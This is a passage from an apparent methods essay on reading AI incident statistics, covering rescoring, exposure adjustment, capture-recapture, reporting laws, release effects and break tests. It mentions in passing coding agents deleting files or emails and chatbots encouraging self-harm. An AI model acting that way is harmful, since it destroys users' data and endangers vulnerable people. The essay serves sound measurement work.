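MIT also plans to reclassify the full set of AIID reports with the new model and prompts. The total number of incidents will stay the same because AIID's editors decide what counts as an incident, but the number classified as severe may change. Anyone who saved the old severity series should replace it instead of adding new months to it.

At the Observatory, the model's scores also determine which posts are counted. If the model, prompt, rubric or passing mark changes, the older posts need rescoring, including those that failed. Rescoring only the 895 posts that passed could lower the old counts but never raise them. About 182,500 others reached the scoring stage and failed. If a new model passed one in a thousand of these, it would add some 180 posts, a fifth of the original number. A random sample of 2,000 would contain only about two of them, so it makes sense to rescore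 every post that narrowly failed and sample the rest. A change to the cheaper model that screens posts before scoring would require rescreening the original 3.4 million.

Running the same model again will change some labels. MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, and average consistency ranged from 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Opus 4.6. Rerunning the old model on some of the old data shows how much of the difference between the old and new models' labels is noise.

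If the older material is no longer available, the next best option is to score a few months with both versions. Suppose the old version accepts 100 incidents and the new one accepts 80 from the same set of candidates. Multiplying the earlier counts by 0.8 puts them on roughly the new scale, as long as the two versions would have differed by the same proportion in the earlier months.

### A monthly routine

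Three habits prevent most of these errors:

1. Save a dated copy of the data every month. It should include each incident's event, report and entry dates, its score, and the candidates that failed. Comparing successive copies shows when each incident arrived, which is all the information a reporting triangle needs.
2. Merge duplicates and rescore the old data whenever the rules or the classifier change. Keep the earlier version, because forecasts made from it should be judged against the data their authors had.
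3. Mark recent months as incomplete, and show the share known and the range beside each nowcast. Pass the whole range on to the forecasting model. In the invented series, a model that treated June as exactly 28 would be far too confident about July.

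## Separating risk from growth in use and in reporting

A rise in the count still has three possible causes once the recent months are clean. Leaving false positives aside, the expected count is the product of exposure, incident rate and reporting probability, so their growth factors multiply too:

**growth in count = growth in exposure × growth in incident rate × growth in reporting probability**

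The Observatory's count grew 4.9-fold from its first window to its last. AI systems may have become 4.9 times as likely to misbehave, people may have used them 4.9 times as much, or incidents may have become 4.9 times as likely to be counted. A 1.7-fold rise in all three would produce the same growth, since 1.7 × 1.7 × 1.7 ≈ 4.9. Collecting data for longer doesn't separate these explanations, because each new month adds one count and three unknowns. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and solving it requires other data or an assumption.

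Health agencies face the same problem, because confirmed cases of a disease rise both when infection spreads and when doctors order more tests. Booth (2026) reported in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that Simon Mylius, a co-author of the Observatory's paper, has been working with others to apply these agencies' techniques to AI incidents. One result is a statistical procedure that corrects AIID's counts for late reports, exposure and media attention, described in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* by Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026). They tested it on self-driving cars and deepfakes, and judged it and similar procedures inadequate for measuring risk on their own. They recommend that a panel of experts interpret the output, using their knowledge of where and how the technology is used.

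### Dividing by use

If a measure of exposure exists, the usual method is a count regression with an offset:

log(expected count in period t) = log(exposure in period t) + a + b × t

The model fixes the coefficient of log exposure at 1 rather than estimating it, as an ordinary regression would. This makes log exposure an offset, so the model describes the expected count per unit of exposure, which grows by a factor of e^b each period, where b is the coefficient of time. The actual counts vary around the expected counts according to a Poisson or negative binomial distribution.

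The Observatory recorded 314 incidents in the 88 days to 8 February 2026 and 319 in the next 32 days. Published figures for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, give a rough example of how use grew over the same period. On 31 March, OpenAI (2026) reported over 2 million weekly Codex users, five times as many as three months earlier. This implies about 0.4 million at the turn of the year, close to the middle of the 88 days. Fortune (2026) reported 1.6 million in early March, more than triple the number in early February, which implies about 0.5 million in early February. The midpoint of these two figures gives an average of about 1.05 million for the 32 days.

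Multiplying users by days gives an exposure of 35.2 million for the longer window and 33.6 million for the shorter one. With only two periods, the regression reduces to

b = ln(319/314) − ln(33.6/35.2) = 0.06

and e^b is 1.06. The daily count rose 2.8-fold, but the count per Codex user rose only 6%. Under a Poisson model, the 95% range for that change runs from a fall of 9% to a rise of 24%.

The next table repeats the calculation with other measures of use. For ChatGPT, it uses about 850 million weekly users in December, from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), and 900 million at the end of March, from OpenAI. The row for tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, is based on Fortune's report that weekly Codex tokens grew fivefold while users tripled, and on the assumption that tokens per user had not changed before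 February. OpenAI's announcement gives no agent-hours, so the last row is based on the assumption that the average user ran agents for twice as long.

| Measure of use | Growth in use | Change in count per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT weekly users | 1.06-fold | up 2.6-fold |
| Codex weekly users | 2.6-fold | up 6% |
| Codex tokens | 3.75-fold | down 25% |
| Codex agent-hours (invented) | 5.25-fold | down 47% |

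Whether the incident rate rose or fell depends on the denominator. The number of ChatGPT users is a poor choice for this series, because most of the growth in agent use happened without much growth in users. The best of the others depends on how incidents arise. If any command an agent runs could delete the wrong file, tokens or agent-hours best approximate the number of opportunities for an incident. If most incidents start with a user's ambiguous request, the number of tasks would be better. The number of users may still affect how many incidents are reported, even if it doesn't affect the risk, because a person whose agent misbehaves ten times in a month may post about it only once.

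Codex is also only one product, and many of the Observatory's incidents involve Claude, Gemini or OpenClaw. Using Codex users as the denominator assumes that use of the other agents grew at the same pace. The summer figures show how much this assumption can distort the rate. Constellation Research's *OpenAI touts broadening Codex usage with 5 million weekly active users* (2026) gives the 5 million figure on 2 June, and a vendor's compilation, Panto's *Codex AI Statistics 2026* (2026), gives 7 million for 13 July. Dividing the Observatory's daily counts by the number of Codex users gives 9.5 incidents per million users in late winter, 1.1 in June and 1.4 in July.

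The offset adjusts only for exposure, so the remaining trend combines the incident rate with the probability that an incident is reported. Reported incidents relative to use fell 85% between late winter and July. Agents may have caused fewer incidents, but people may also have tired of posting about deleted files. The mix of users may have mattered too, since by June a fifth of Codex users were knowledge workers, who may be less likely than programmers to share a screenshot on X.

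Fixing the coefficient on log exposure at 1 assumes that doubling use doubles incidents, which is wrong if newcomers make more mistakes or give agents easier work. Estimating the coefficient instead rarely helps with a short series. If use grows by a steady percentage each month, log exposure is a straight line in time, and the regression can't distinguish its effect from the time trend.

### When the denominator supplies the answer

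Databases mostly miss cases in which chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when users seek support. Mengesha and colleagues, including Mylius, estimated how often this happens in the United States. To estimate exposure, they started with OpenAI's statement that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that share to all chatbots gives 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They based the share of bad responses on OpenAI's tests of successive models, which suggest about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

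Multiplying the number of conversations by the share that were harmful gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. That is a 1.7-fold increase, even though the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%, because the number of conversations tripled. Over the same two years, matching AIID entries rose from 2 to 12. A forecaster with only the database would have seen a sixfold increase in a harm that was apparently becoming less common per conversation.

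Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Their simulation, which drew these errors independently, gave a 59% probability that the rate fell while exposure rose, 10% that both rose, and 32% that the data could not support a classification. But the harm estimate is a multiple of the exposure estimate, so an error in the number of conversations cancels out when harm is divided by exposure. The answer depends on whether OpenAI's tests, which used deliberately challenging conversations, represent how all chatbots respond to ordinary users, and hardly at all on the incident data.

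Proxies can be even further from actual use. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues counted the "stars" that developers had given to eight software repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and halved each star's weight every 24 months. Stars show that developers noticed a tool, but a criminal can use it to produce thousands of videos without adding a star. Abraham and colleagues therefore present the result as a pattern in reporting relative to the availability of tools, not as a measure of risk.

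### Comparing the count with other series

A comparison series can correct for changes in reporting if those changes affect it in the same way as the incident count. Shaffer Shane and colleagues used two such series, both drawn from posts on X.

| Series | First window | Last window | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
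| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

Incidents grew 2.9 times as fast as the screened posts and 3.9 times as fast as the negative ones. The paper's statistical tests make chance a very unlikely explanation for either difference. A general increase in posting or complaining about AI is also unlikely to fully explain the differences, since it should have raised all three series by similar proportions.

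More use of agents remains possible. Suppose agent use grew 4.9-fold, every kind of post about agents grew with it, and posts about all other AI products stayed level. If agents accounted for a share s of a comparison series at the start, that series would grow by a factor of

1 + s × (4.9 − 1)

A share of 18% gives growth of 1.7, and a share of 7% gives 1.3. So if about 18% of the screened posts and 7% of the negative posts in autumn 2025 concerned agents, greater use would reproduce all three growth figures without any change in how agents behave. Those shares seem plausible for a period when far more people used chatbots than agents. Sorting a few hundred of the autumn posts by product would test them.

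The comparison doesn't rule out a growing habit of posting screenshots either. If people were simply attaching more pictures of all kinds, the screened series should rise too, since every post in it has an image or a chat link. But a meme about a lying chatbot can pass the first screening, while a legible record of an agent's commands can also earn a score of 5. If the share of people complaining about a genuine incident who included such a record rose from 20% in autumn to 57% by March, that would account for the whole 2.9-fold difference.

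A better comparison would be screenshots of ordinary faults in the same agents, such as crashes and failed builds. The people who post them use the same products and have much the same habits, so growth in use and in screenshots should affect both series about equally. Epidemiologists call this a negative control. The Observatory may already have much of this data, because its scoring prompt gives lower scores to posts that show mundane errors. The comparison would still be reliable only if the rate of mundane errors stayed steady. If coding agents crash less often as they improve, the ratio of misbehaviour to crashes will rise even if misbehaviour per session stays the same.

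The OECD divides incidents by all AI news, and that share has fallen, which points in the opposite direction. The share can fall for reasons unrelated to safety, such as more stories about stock market listings, new laws and data centres. If incidents in the news rise from 300 to 400 a month while AI stories rise from 10,000 to 20,000, the share drops from 3% to 2%. The share would track the incident rate only if AI news grew in proportion to the use of AI multiplied by the chance that an incident makes the news. Incident totals also depend on attention, and Atherton acknowledged to Booth that greater media scrutiny explains part of AIID's rise.

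Adjusting for attention can also remove part of a real increase. Abraham and colleagues included Google searches for "deepfake" in their regression to allow for media interest. A wave of deepfake fraud would make more people search for the word, so the adjustment would hide part of the increase in fraud. Attention to AI in general is a safer but weaker control than attention to the harm being counted.

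### Counting only the most serious incidents

Another approach is to count only incidents too serious to go unreported. If nearly all such incidents are reported throughout the period, changes in reporting can't explain a trend. MIT's tracker lets users select AIID incidents above a chosen level of harm, so such a series is easy to produce. But incidents above that level can still go unreported, and MIT warns that voluntary submissions bias the sample.

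Counts of AI incidents may miss even deaths. A fatal collision with a driverless car leaves a wreck and a police report, but a chatbot's role in a suicide may become known only if relatives find the conversation. The Observatory's score out of 9 is also unsuitable for selecting serious incidents, because it mainly reflects the strength of the evidence. The scoring model's separate score for harm would be better.

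The numbers are also small. After removing duplicates and general stories from the OECD's monitor, Mengesha and colleagues counted one individual case of chatbot-related suicide or self-harm in the United States in 2024 and three in 2025. If the true rate had been the same in both years, at least three of the four cases would fall in the second year 31% of the time. Growth in use would make that split more likely.

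### Estimating missing incidents from two databases

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then checking how many in a second catch have marks. The same calculation, called capture-recapture, works for two incident databases. Suppose database A has 60 incidents for a year, database B has 40, and 12 appear in both. A therefore found 12 of B's 40, or 30%. If A found 30% of all incidents, its 60 entries imply a total of 200:

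N = (60 × 40) / 12 = 200

The databases together list only 88 distinct incidents, so an estimated 112 are missing from both. The estimate is imprecise because it relies on just 12 incidents that appear in both databases. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated total from 200 to 191, with a 95% range of roughly 120 to 265.

The method assumes that appearing in one database makes an incident neither more nor less likely to appear in the other. This assumption fails when AI databases draw on the same newspapers. Suppose again that 200 incidents happened, but 40 made headlines. Database A records 90% of those 40 and database B records 70%. Of the other 160, A records 15% and B records 7.5%. The databases still contain 60 and 40 incidents, but they now share 27. The formula gives a total of 89, less than half the true number, although neither database copied from the other.

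Copying between databases makes this worse. The OECD's entry about the Observatory's July total exists only because the Observatory published a number. In the chatbot study, Mengesha and colleagues cut the OECD monitor's 77 matches for 2025 to three individual cases, so duplicates and general stories have to be removed before estimating a total. If editors instead skip incidents that another database already covers, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

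Capture-recapture works better with databases that draw on different sources, so posts on X and insurance claims would make a better pair than two news monitors. With a third database, a statistician can estimate the dependence between each pair, but only by assuming that no further dependence links all three. Because the best-known AI incident databases rely on the press, the capture-recapture total is best read as a rough minimum.

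The overlap can also show whether reporting has changed. If A contained 30% of B's incidents last year and 60% this year, A's coverage has probably improved, and some of the growth in A's count is due to that rather than to greater risk. This comparison is valid only if the dependence between A and B is stable, which is a weaker condition than independence.

### Bounds

Without a usable second database, a forecaster can still set plausible bounds on how much the reporting probability changed between windows and calculate the resulting range of growth in incidents. It makes more sense to bound the change than the probability in each window, because only the change matters for a trend. If the probability could be anywhere from 0.5% to 5% in each window separately, a 4.9-fold rise in the count could reflect anything from a halving of incidents to a 49-fold rise. That range allows for a tenfold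 change in reporting in either direction, which is hard to believe because the Observatory searched the same site with the same scoring model in both windows.

The table shows how much the Observatory's incident rate would have changed under different assumptions about use and reporting.

| | Reporting unchanged | Reporting up 1.5-fold | Reporting up 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use unchanged** | 4.9 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
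| **Use doubled** | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| **Use up 4-fold** | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The rate rose if growth in use times growth in reporting was less than 4.9, the factor by which the count grew. Codex use grew about 2.6-fold between the turn of the year and late winter alone. If total agent use grew fourfold between the first and last windows, a 23% rise in the reporting probability would explain the rest of the count's increase. Someone who thinks most of the Observatory's incidents came from products that grew more slowly can reasonably believe that the rate doubled. The table shows whether such a disagreement is about growth in use or growth in reporting.

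Mengesha and colleagues also treat the number of recorded incidents as a floor on the true number, though false positives can make that floor too high. They decline to give an estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

### When the law requires reports

A legal duty to report can suddenly raise the reporting probability. Suppose 1,000 incidents happen every month and 2% enter a public database, adding 20 entries. A new law then covers the 50 most serious incidents, and 60% of those become public. The other 950 still produce 19 entries, but the 50 now produce 30 instead of one. The monthly count rises to 49 even though the systems haven't changed. The increase would be smaller if the press was already finding many of the serious cases. It may also take months to appear in full, as companies learn the rules and start searching their logs.

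Monthly changes in AIID's press-based count of self-driving car incidents gave almost no indication of changes in California's compulsory count. California requires companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with AIID's entries from 2019 to early 2025. AIID had at most four incidents in a month, while the state had up to 22. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, and shifting one against the other by up to six months never produced a statistically significant match. Some of the mismatch comes from differences in coverage, since AIID includes a few crashes outside California.

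Abraham and colleagues also used the mileage figures to calculate AIID incidents per million miles, which declined while the raw count stayed flat. They conclude that the number of incidents is explained by more driving rather than greater danger. The decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the data are also consistent with a flat or slightly rising rate.

AI-specific duties are narrower and have start dates spread over several years.

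| Law | Who must report | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier AI developers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier AI developers | 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | August 2026 on paper, December 2027 and August 2028 in practice |

Sources give different start dates for the incident-reporting duty in Article 73 of the EU AI Act. It was due to apply from August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed much of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and law enforcement and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already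 have their own safety rules. The regulation does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, and an online edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* still shows 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk were postponed, so the duty has little to apply to until they take effect. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, takes the same view in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which gives the two later dates for incident reporting.

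Even then, the increase in reporting may be gradual, because systems already on the market before the new dates generally fall under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly. National authorities will receive most of the reports, but the EU's AI Office will receive those from companies whose systems run on their own general-purpose models, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has to combine or publish these reports.

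The two American laws cover a handful of companies and only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. Neither requires individual reports to be public. These duties therefore shouldn't cause a large, immediate jump in AIID's count, and are even less likely to cause one in the Observatory's, which comes from posts on X. A jump is more likely if a regulator publishes its totals or a journalist obtains a batch of reports. It would then appear on the date of publication, which could be long after the law took effect.

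The safest treatment is to record how each incident became known and keep those that came to light through a legal duty in a separate series. The voluntary series can then be compared across the date the duty took effect. If the two are already mixed, the forecaster can add a regression term that is 0 before that date and 1 after it. The term will absorb the step caused by the duty, but also any real change in the incident rate that happened at the same time.

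## Reading the series around model releases

A reporting law mainly changes the reporting probability, starting on a known date. A model release also has a known date, but it can change exposure, the incident rate and the reporting probability, all at different speeds. People may post about a new model on its first day, take months to adopt it, and have fewer incidents once its developer has fixed the worst faults.

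### Four shapes

In each row of this invented table, a release happens at the start of March.

| Shape | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse of attention | 20 | 20 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 20 |
| Lasting step | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Change of slope | 20 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 | 36 |
| Fall as faults are fixed | 20 | 20 | 40 | 34 | 28 | 24 |

A pulse occurs when news coverage prompts people to notice incidents and post about them. A clear example followed New Zealand's 2017 switch of 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. In *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020) counted the side-effect reports sent to the national monitoring centre. There were 6 a month before any press coverage, 26 a month after newspaper stories in early 2018, and 79 a month from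 September to December, after television news covered the switch. Reports then fell back to roughly the old level, although the drug had not changed. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects notice or feel more of them. Similarly, someone who has just read about rogue agents may mistake an agent's misunderstanding for disobedience.

The incident rate is likely to show a lasting step when a company makes a new model the default for all its existing users. Use stays the same, but if the new model more often acts without asking, the rate moves to a new level immediately. Gradual adoption changes the slope instead, because exposure keeps growing for months after the launch.

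The count can also start high and fall as the developer repairs the product or users learn to handle it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues note that a viral incident forced Replit to update its coding agent. The arthritis drug iguratimod provides better evidence that such measures work. According to *Effectiveness of drug safety measures*, its side effects were most common just after launch and fell significantly once the manufacturer issued warnings and promoted appropriate use. The manufacturer monitored every patient rather than relying on voluntary reports, so fading interest among reporters can't explain the fall.

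The pulse and the repaired product both give a count of 40 in March, so a forecaster at the end of that month can't distinguish them. The step and the change of slope are also hard to tell apart at first, since chance variation in a count of 24 or 30 is about 5 either way.

### The Weber effect

Drug-safety researchers have long debated whether side-effect reports follow a typical pattern after a drug's launch. In 1984, J.C.P. Weber observed that reports for seven anti-inflammatory drugs in Britain peaked at the end of the drugs' second year on the market and then declined. Textbooks still cite this pattern, known as the Weber effect.

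Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues (2014), in *The Weber Effect*, note two details that later accounts often omit. British guidelines at the time told doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for two years, so the peak coincided with the end of that period. Weber also attributed the decline entirely to fewer reports of mild reactions and found that doctors kept reporting serious ones at a fairly constant rate.

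Later studies have not found the effect consistently. Hoffman and colleagues examined 334,984 reports on 62 drugs that American regulators approved between 2006 and 2010. Reports typically rose for about three quarters and then stayed level until the end of the fourth year. Of the 42 drugs with long enough records, only six had a statistically significant decline after the second year. Four of the five authors worked for a drug-safety data company, but others have reached similar conclusions. *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs* (Arora, Jalali and Vohora, 2017) found five different patterns among 15 cancer drugs, none identical to Weber's. Reports on four of the drugs rose every year for five years, and reports on two others hit a low in the second year. *Diverging Safety Signals* found the effect in only one of three treatments for spinal muscular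 atrophy.

Growth in use and in reporting may hide some declines. Arora and colleagues could divide reports by estimated sales for seven of their drugs, and this rate fell in the second year for five of them. Reports on the cancer drug pemetrexed peaked in the second year, but reports per unit sold fell throughout the five years. Total yearly reports to the American database also more than doubled between 2006 and 2010, so a drug with a steady count made up a shrinking share of the total.

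A forecaster therefore shouldn't assume that incidents involving a new AI model will peak and decline on a fixed schedule. A newer model may replace it before the decline is over. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.2-Codex in December 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

Weber's distinction between mild and serious reactions is more useful. If reports of minor incidents decline after a launch while reports of serious ones hold steady, people have probably lost interest in posting about small problems. If both decline, repairs are a more likely explanation. The Observatory's harm scores could separate the two groups, though serious incidents may be too rare for a firm answer.

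### Measuring a break at a known date

The standard method for estimating the effect of a dated event is interrupted time series regression, which *Impact of China's zero mark-up drug policy on drug cost* credits to the statisticians Box and Tiao in 1975. It fits one trend before the event and another after it, so that growth already under way doesn't count as an effect. For counts, a suitable form is

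log(expected count in month t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃(t − T)D

where T is the month of the release, and D is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The coefficients have these meanings:

- β₀ is the logarithm of the expected count at t = 0.
- β₁ is the trend before the release. The count grows by a factor of e^β₁ each month.
- β₂ is the jump at the release. The count becomes e^β₂ times what the old trend would have given for month T.
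- β₃ is the change in the trend. After the release, the monthly growth factor becomes e^(β₁ + β₃).

A lasting step gives a positive β₂ and a β₃ near zero, while a high start followed by repairs gives a positive β₂ and a negative β₃. A pulse needs another term that switches off when the attention ends.

After correction, the invented series from the section on late reports is 20, 20, 26, 26, 26, 28. Suppose a release happened at the start of March. The trend before March is flat and projects 20 for that month. The line fitted to the months from March onward starts at 25.6 and grows by 2% a month. The estimated jump is from 20 to 25.6, or 28%.

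This estimate is almost worthless, because the earlier trend rests on two months. If February's count had been 24, which is well within chance variation, the trend would have projected 29 for March, and the estimate would have been an 11% fall instead of a 28% jump. Under a Poisson model, the 95% range runs from a 54% fall to a 3.6-fold rise, even before accounting for uncertainty in the nowcasts.

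The next table shows how large an estimated jump must be to stand out from chance at the 95% level when the count averages about 20 a month. The last column uses the negative binomial model with k = 5.

| Months on each side | Poisson counts | Clustered counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.9-fold | 11-fold |
| 4 | 1.9-fold | 4.3-fold |
| 8 | 1.6-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 12 | 1.4-fold | 2.2-fold |

The test would detect a true jump of exactly the size shown only about half the time. The figures also hold only if months are independent. If one month's deviation carries over to the next, the regression needs an extra term for that correlation, which is hard to estimate well from a short series.

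Published guidance varies on how many months are needed before and after a release. *The performance of interrupted time series designs* explains that fitting the slopes takes at least two on each side, while *Exogenous shocks and citizens' satisfaction with governmental policies* cites a minimum of eight. Even ten may not be enough. By a rule of thumb in *Implementation and Evaluation of a Wiki Involving Multiple Stakeholders Including Patients*, ten on each side give an 80% chance of detecting a jump of five standard deviations, and only when the correlation between neighbouring points exceeds 0.4. For Poisson counts averaging 20, a jump that large would more than double the count.

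MacKrill and colleagues' regression used nine months of data, five from before any coverage and four from during the television coverage. Reports rose thirteenfold, but the p-value was as high as 0.046. One reason is that the model fitted a single step to the last four months, when reports varied widely (mean 79, standard deviation 60).

### Nine releases in five months

The Observatory's series has no long quiet period before or after a release. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list nine releases or groups of releases during their study, and say these are only some of the widely used ones.

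| Month | Releases listed |
|---|---|
| October 2025, from the 12th | None |
| November 2025 | Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5, OpenClaw |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex |
| January 2026 | None |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| March 2026, to the 12th | GPT-5.4 |

About two thirds of the days in the study fall in a month with a listed release, so a break unrelated to any release would land in such a month about two times in three. Even if every release-driven break landed in such a month, a match would multiply the odds that a release caused the break by only 1.5. The evidence for any particular release is weaker still, since November alone had four.

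A regression could include all nine releases, but each one adds two coefficients, one for a jump and one for a change of slope. The full model would have 20 coefficients and only five monthly counts to estimate them from. Daily data would provide 152 counts, but the terms for two releases a few days apart would still be nearly identical.

Waiting for more data doesn't solve this problem. Getting eight months of data on each side of a release, with no other launch nearby, would require a gap of about 16 months, but the longest gap in this list is under three months.

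The effect of a release may also come long after its date. OpenClaw appears in the list under November, but the viral incident in which it deleted emails happened on 23 February. The story may have prompted other users to report their own incidents, which would look like an effect of the models released in February.

The later counts weaken the explanation that February's releases permanently raised the rate to 10 incidents a day. June averaged 5.3 a day, so a permanent rise would fit only if falling use, repairs or a change in reporting had since roughly halved the count.

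### Comparisons that would help

Labelling incidents by model would let analysts compare products. The Observatory's scoring prompt already includes an instruction to list the models that each post mentions or shows. Suppose incidents involving one company's agents rise from 10 in the month before a release to 24 in the month after, while incidents involving its rivals' agents rise from 10 to 15. If wider trends affected all products equally, they explain a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of 2.4/1.5 = 1.6 for the release. With so few incidents, the 95% Poisson range for that factor is 0.5 to 4.8. Ten times as many incidents would narrow it to between 1.1 and 2.3.

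The comparison should include all of the company's models, because a new one starts with no incidents and takes users from its predecessor. The comparison will exaggerate the release's effect if users also leave rival products for the new model. Attention to one model can also increase reports about its rivals. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* describes an analysis in which side-effect reports increased both for a drug in the news and for drugs that worked in the same way. Rivals are therefore a reasonable control for publicity but a poor guide to what the total count would have been without the release.

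Staggered access makes it easier to separate a model's effect on incidents from the effect of publicity. If a company opens a model to customers in one country in March and in another in May, people in both may read about it in March, but only those in the first country can have incidents with it. If incidents rose in each country when access began there, publicity would be an unlikely explanation. The same comparison works between groups of customers, although companies may give early access to their most experienced users, who could have fewer accidents. The database would also need to record each user's country or customer group, which a screenshot on X may not show.

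Forecasters should choose the releases to test before they look at the counts. If none of nine releases had an effect, nine independent tests at the 5% level would have a 37% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Trying several shapes and delays for each release increases that chance. Forecasters can avoid this increase by first writing a short dated note that names the release, the products it should affect, the expected shape and the months to compare. Searching for a break at an unknown date needs a stricter test.

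### The surge in software flaws

Occasionally a change is large enough to see without a regression. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could autonomously find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Epoch AI, a research group, then tracked new entries in the CVE list, a public catalogue of such flaws. It counted only high- and critical-severity entries from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux, to avoid noisy submissions from less reputable sources.

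These organisations published about 1,550 entries in June and 2,500 in July, roughly three and five times the monthly record before the announcement, which was about 490. One company's monthly batch of fixes can't explain the rise. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July batch. Even if all of them were severe enough for Epoch AI's count, they would make up only about a quarter of July's total.

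The figures for the latest months were still changing. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), Epoch AI's first version of the analysis, put June at about 1,300 on 2 July, and the later figure is 19% higher. Epoch AI also raised the old record from about 440 to 490, because organisations continue to score and amend entries after publishing them.

The increase is a real rise in the number of flaws discovered, but this can happen without the software becoming more dangerous. Suppose some software contains 10,000 serious undiscovered flaws, and researchers find 1% of them a month. They publish 100 in the first month. With a better tool that finds 5% a month, they would publish 500 from the same software. If developers repair every flaw the researchers find and add no new ones, about 5,400 flaws remain after a year with the better tool, compared with 8,900 without it. The better tool's monthly count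 falls to about 280 by the twelfth month because fewer flaws are left to find.

Epoch AI is almost certain that easier discovery explains some of the rise, and says greater interest in looking for bugs may also have contributed. Published entries also lag behind discoveries. Anthropic says that Project Glasswing, its effort to secure critical software, has found over 10,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, more than twice the combined total for June and July. The two figures may cover different software, but a backlog of that size could keep the published count high for months after discovery slows.

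Forecasts based on the earlier trend were far too low. The security organisation FIRST had predicted 66,000 CVE entries of all severities for 2026. The count passed that total in September, according to DefectDojo's *The 2026 CVE Forecast Fell in September. This Is Just the Beginning*. By 13 November there were over 100,000 entries, more than double the number for all of 2025.

Harm may also have increased. Attackers can use similar tools, and a published flaw shows them where to look in unpatched systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. According to *Google* (Kovacs, 2026), a news report on the same analysis, the flaws that AI finds are also more likely to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Patches can cause damage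 too, and Hendrix and Faler link outages at Microsoft, Apple and other organisations in November to rushed patches.

Measuring harm therefore requires separate data on attacks and outages. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, likewise advises security teams to consider evidence of exploitation, their systems' exposure and the business impact when deciding what to fix first.

The age of the flaws would help show how much of the surge comes from better detection. If most of July's entries concern code written before April, the new models found those flaws but did not create them. The dates of AI incidents can be checked in the same way. When a developer installs a better monitor and starts disclosing what it catches, incidents that happened before the installation reflect better detection, even if they sharply raise the count on the day of disclosure.

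## Testing for a break in the trend

A trend break is a lasting change in the level or growth rate of a series. Forecasters often suspect one because the recent counts look high, not because they had picked out a model release in advance. Choosing the date after seeing the data makes a break look more convincing than it is. Six invented monthly counts are enough to show by how much:

4, 6, 5, 12, 14, 11

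### One date or five

Suppose a forecaster decided before seeing any counts to test for a break after month 3. The series has 52 incidents, 15 in the first three months and 37 in the last three. If the expected count never changed and incidents are independent, each incident was equally likely to fall in either half, so the number in the first half behaves like the number of heads in 52 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, is 0.003.

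A forecaster who picked month 3 after looking at the counts could have put the break in any of five places. The likelihood ratio statistic measures how uneven each split is:

G = 2 × [before × ln(before / expected before) + after × ln(after / expected after)]

The expected numbers come from spreading the 52 incidents evenly over the six months.

| Break after month | Incidents before | Incidents after | Expected before | Expected after | G |
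|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 48 | 8.7 | 43.3 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 10 | 42 | 17.3 | 34.7 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 15 | 37 | 26 | 26 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 27 | 25 | 34.7 | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 41 | 11 | 43.3 | 8.7 | 0.7 |

If nothing has changed, G exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time at a single date chosen in advance. Here it exceeds 3.84 at three of the five dates. Someone who had planned to test a release at the end of month 2 would find a significant break and might attribute it to the wrong release. Boldea and Hall (2025) warn in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* that a significant result at a known date may reflect a change at another date.

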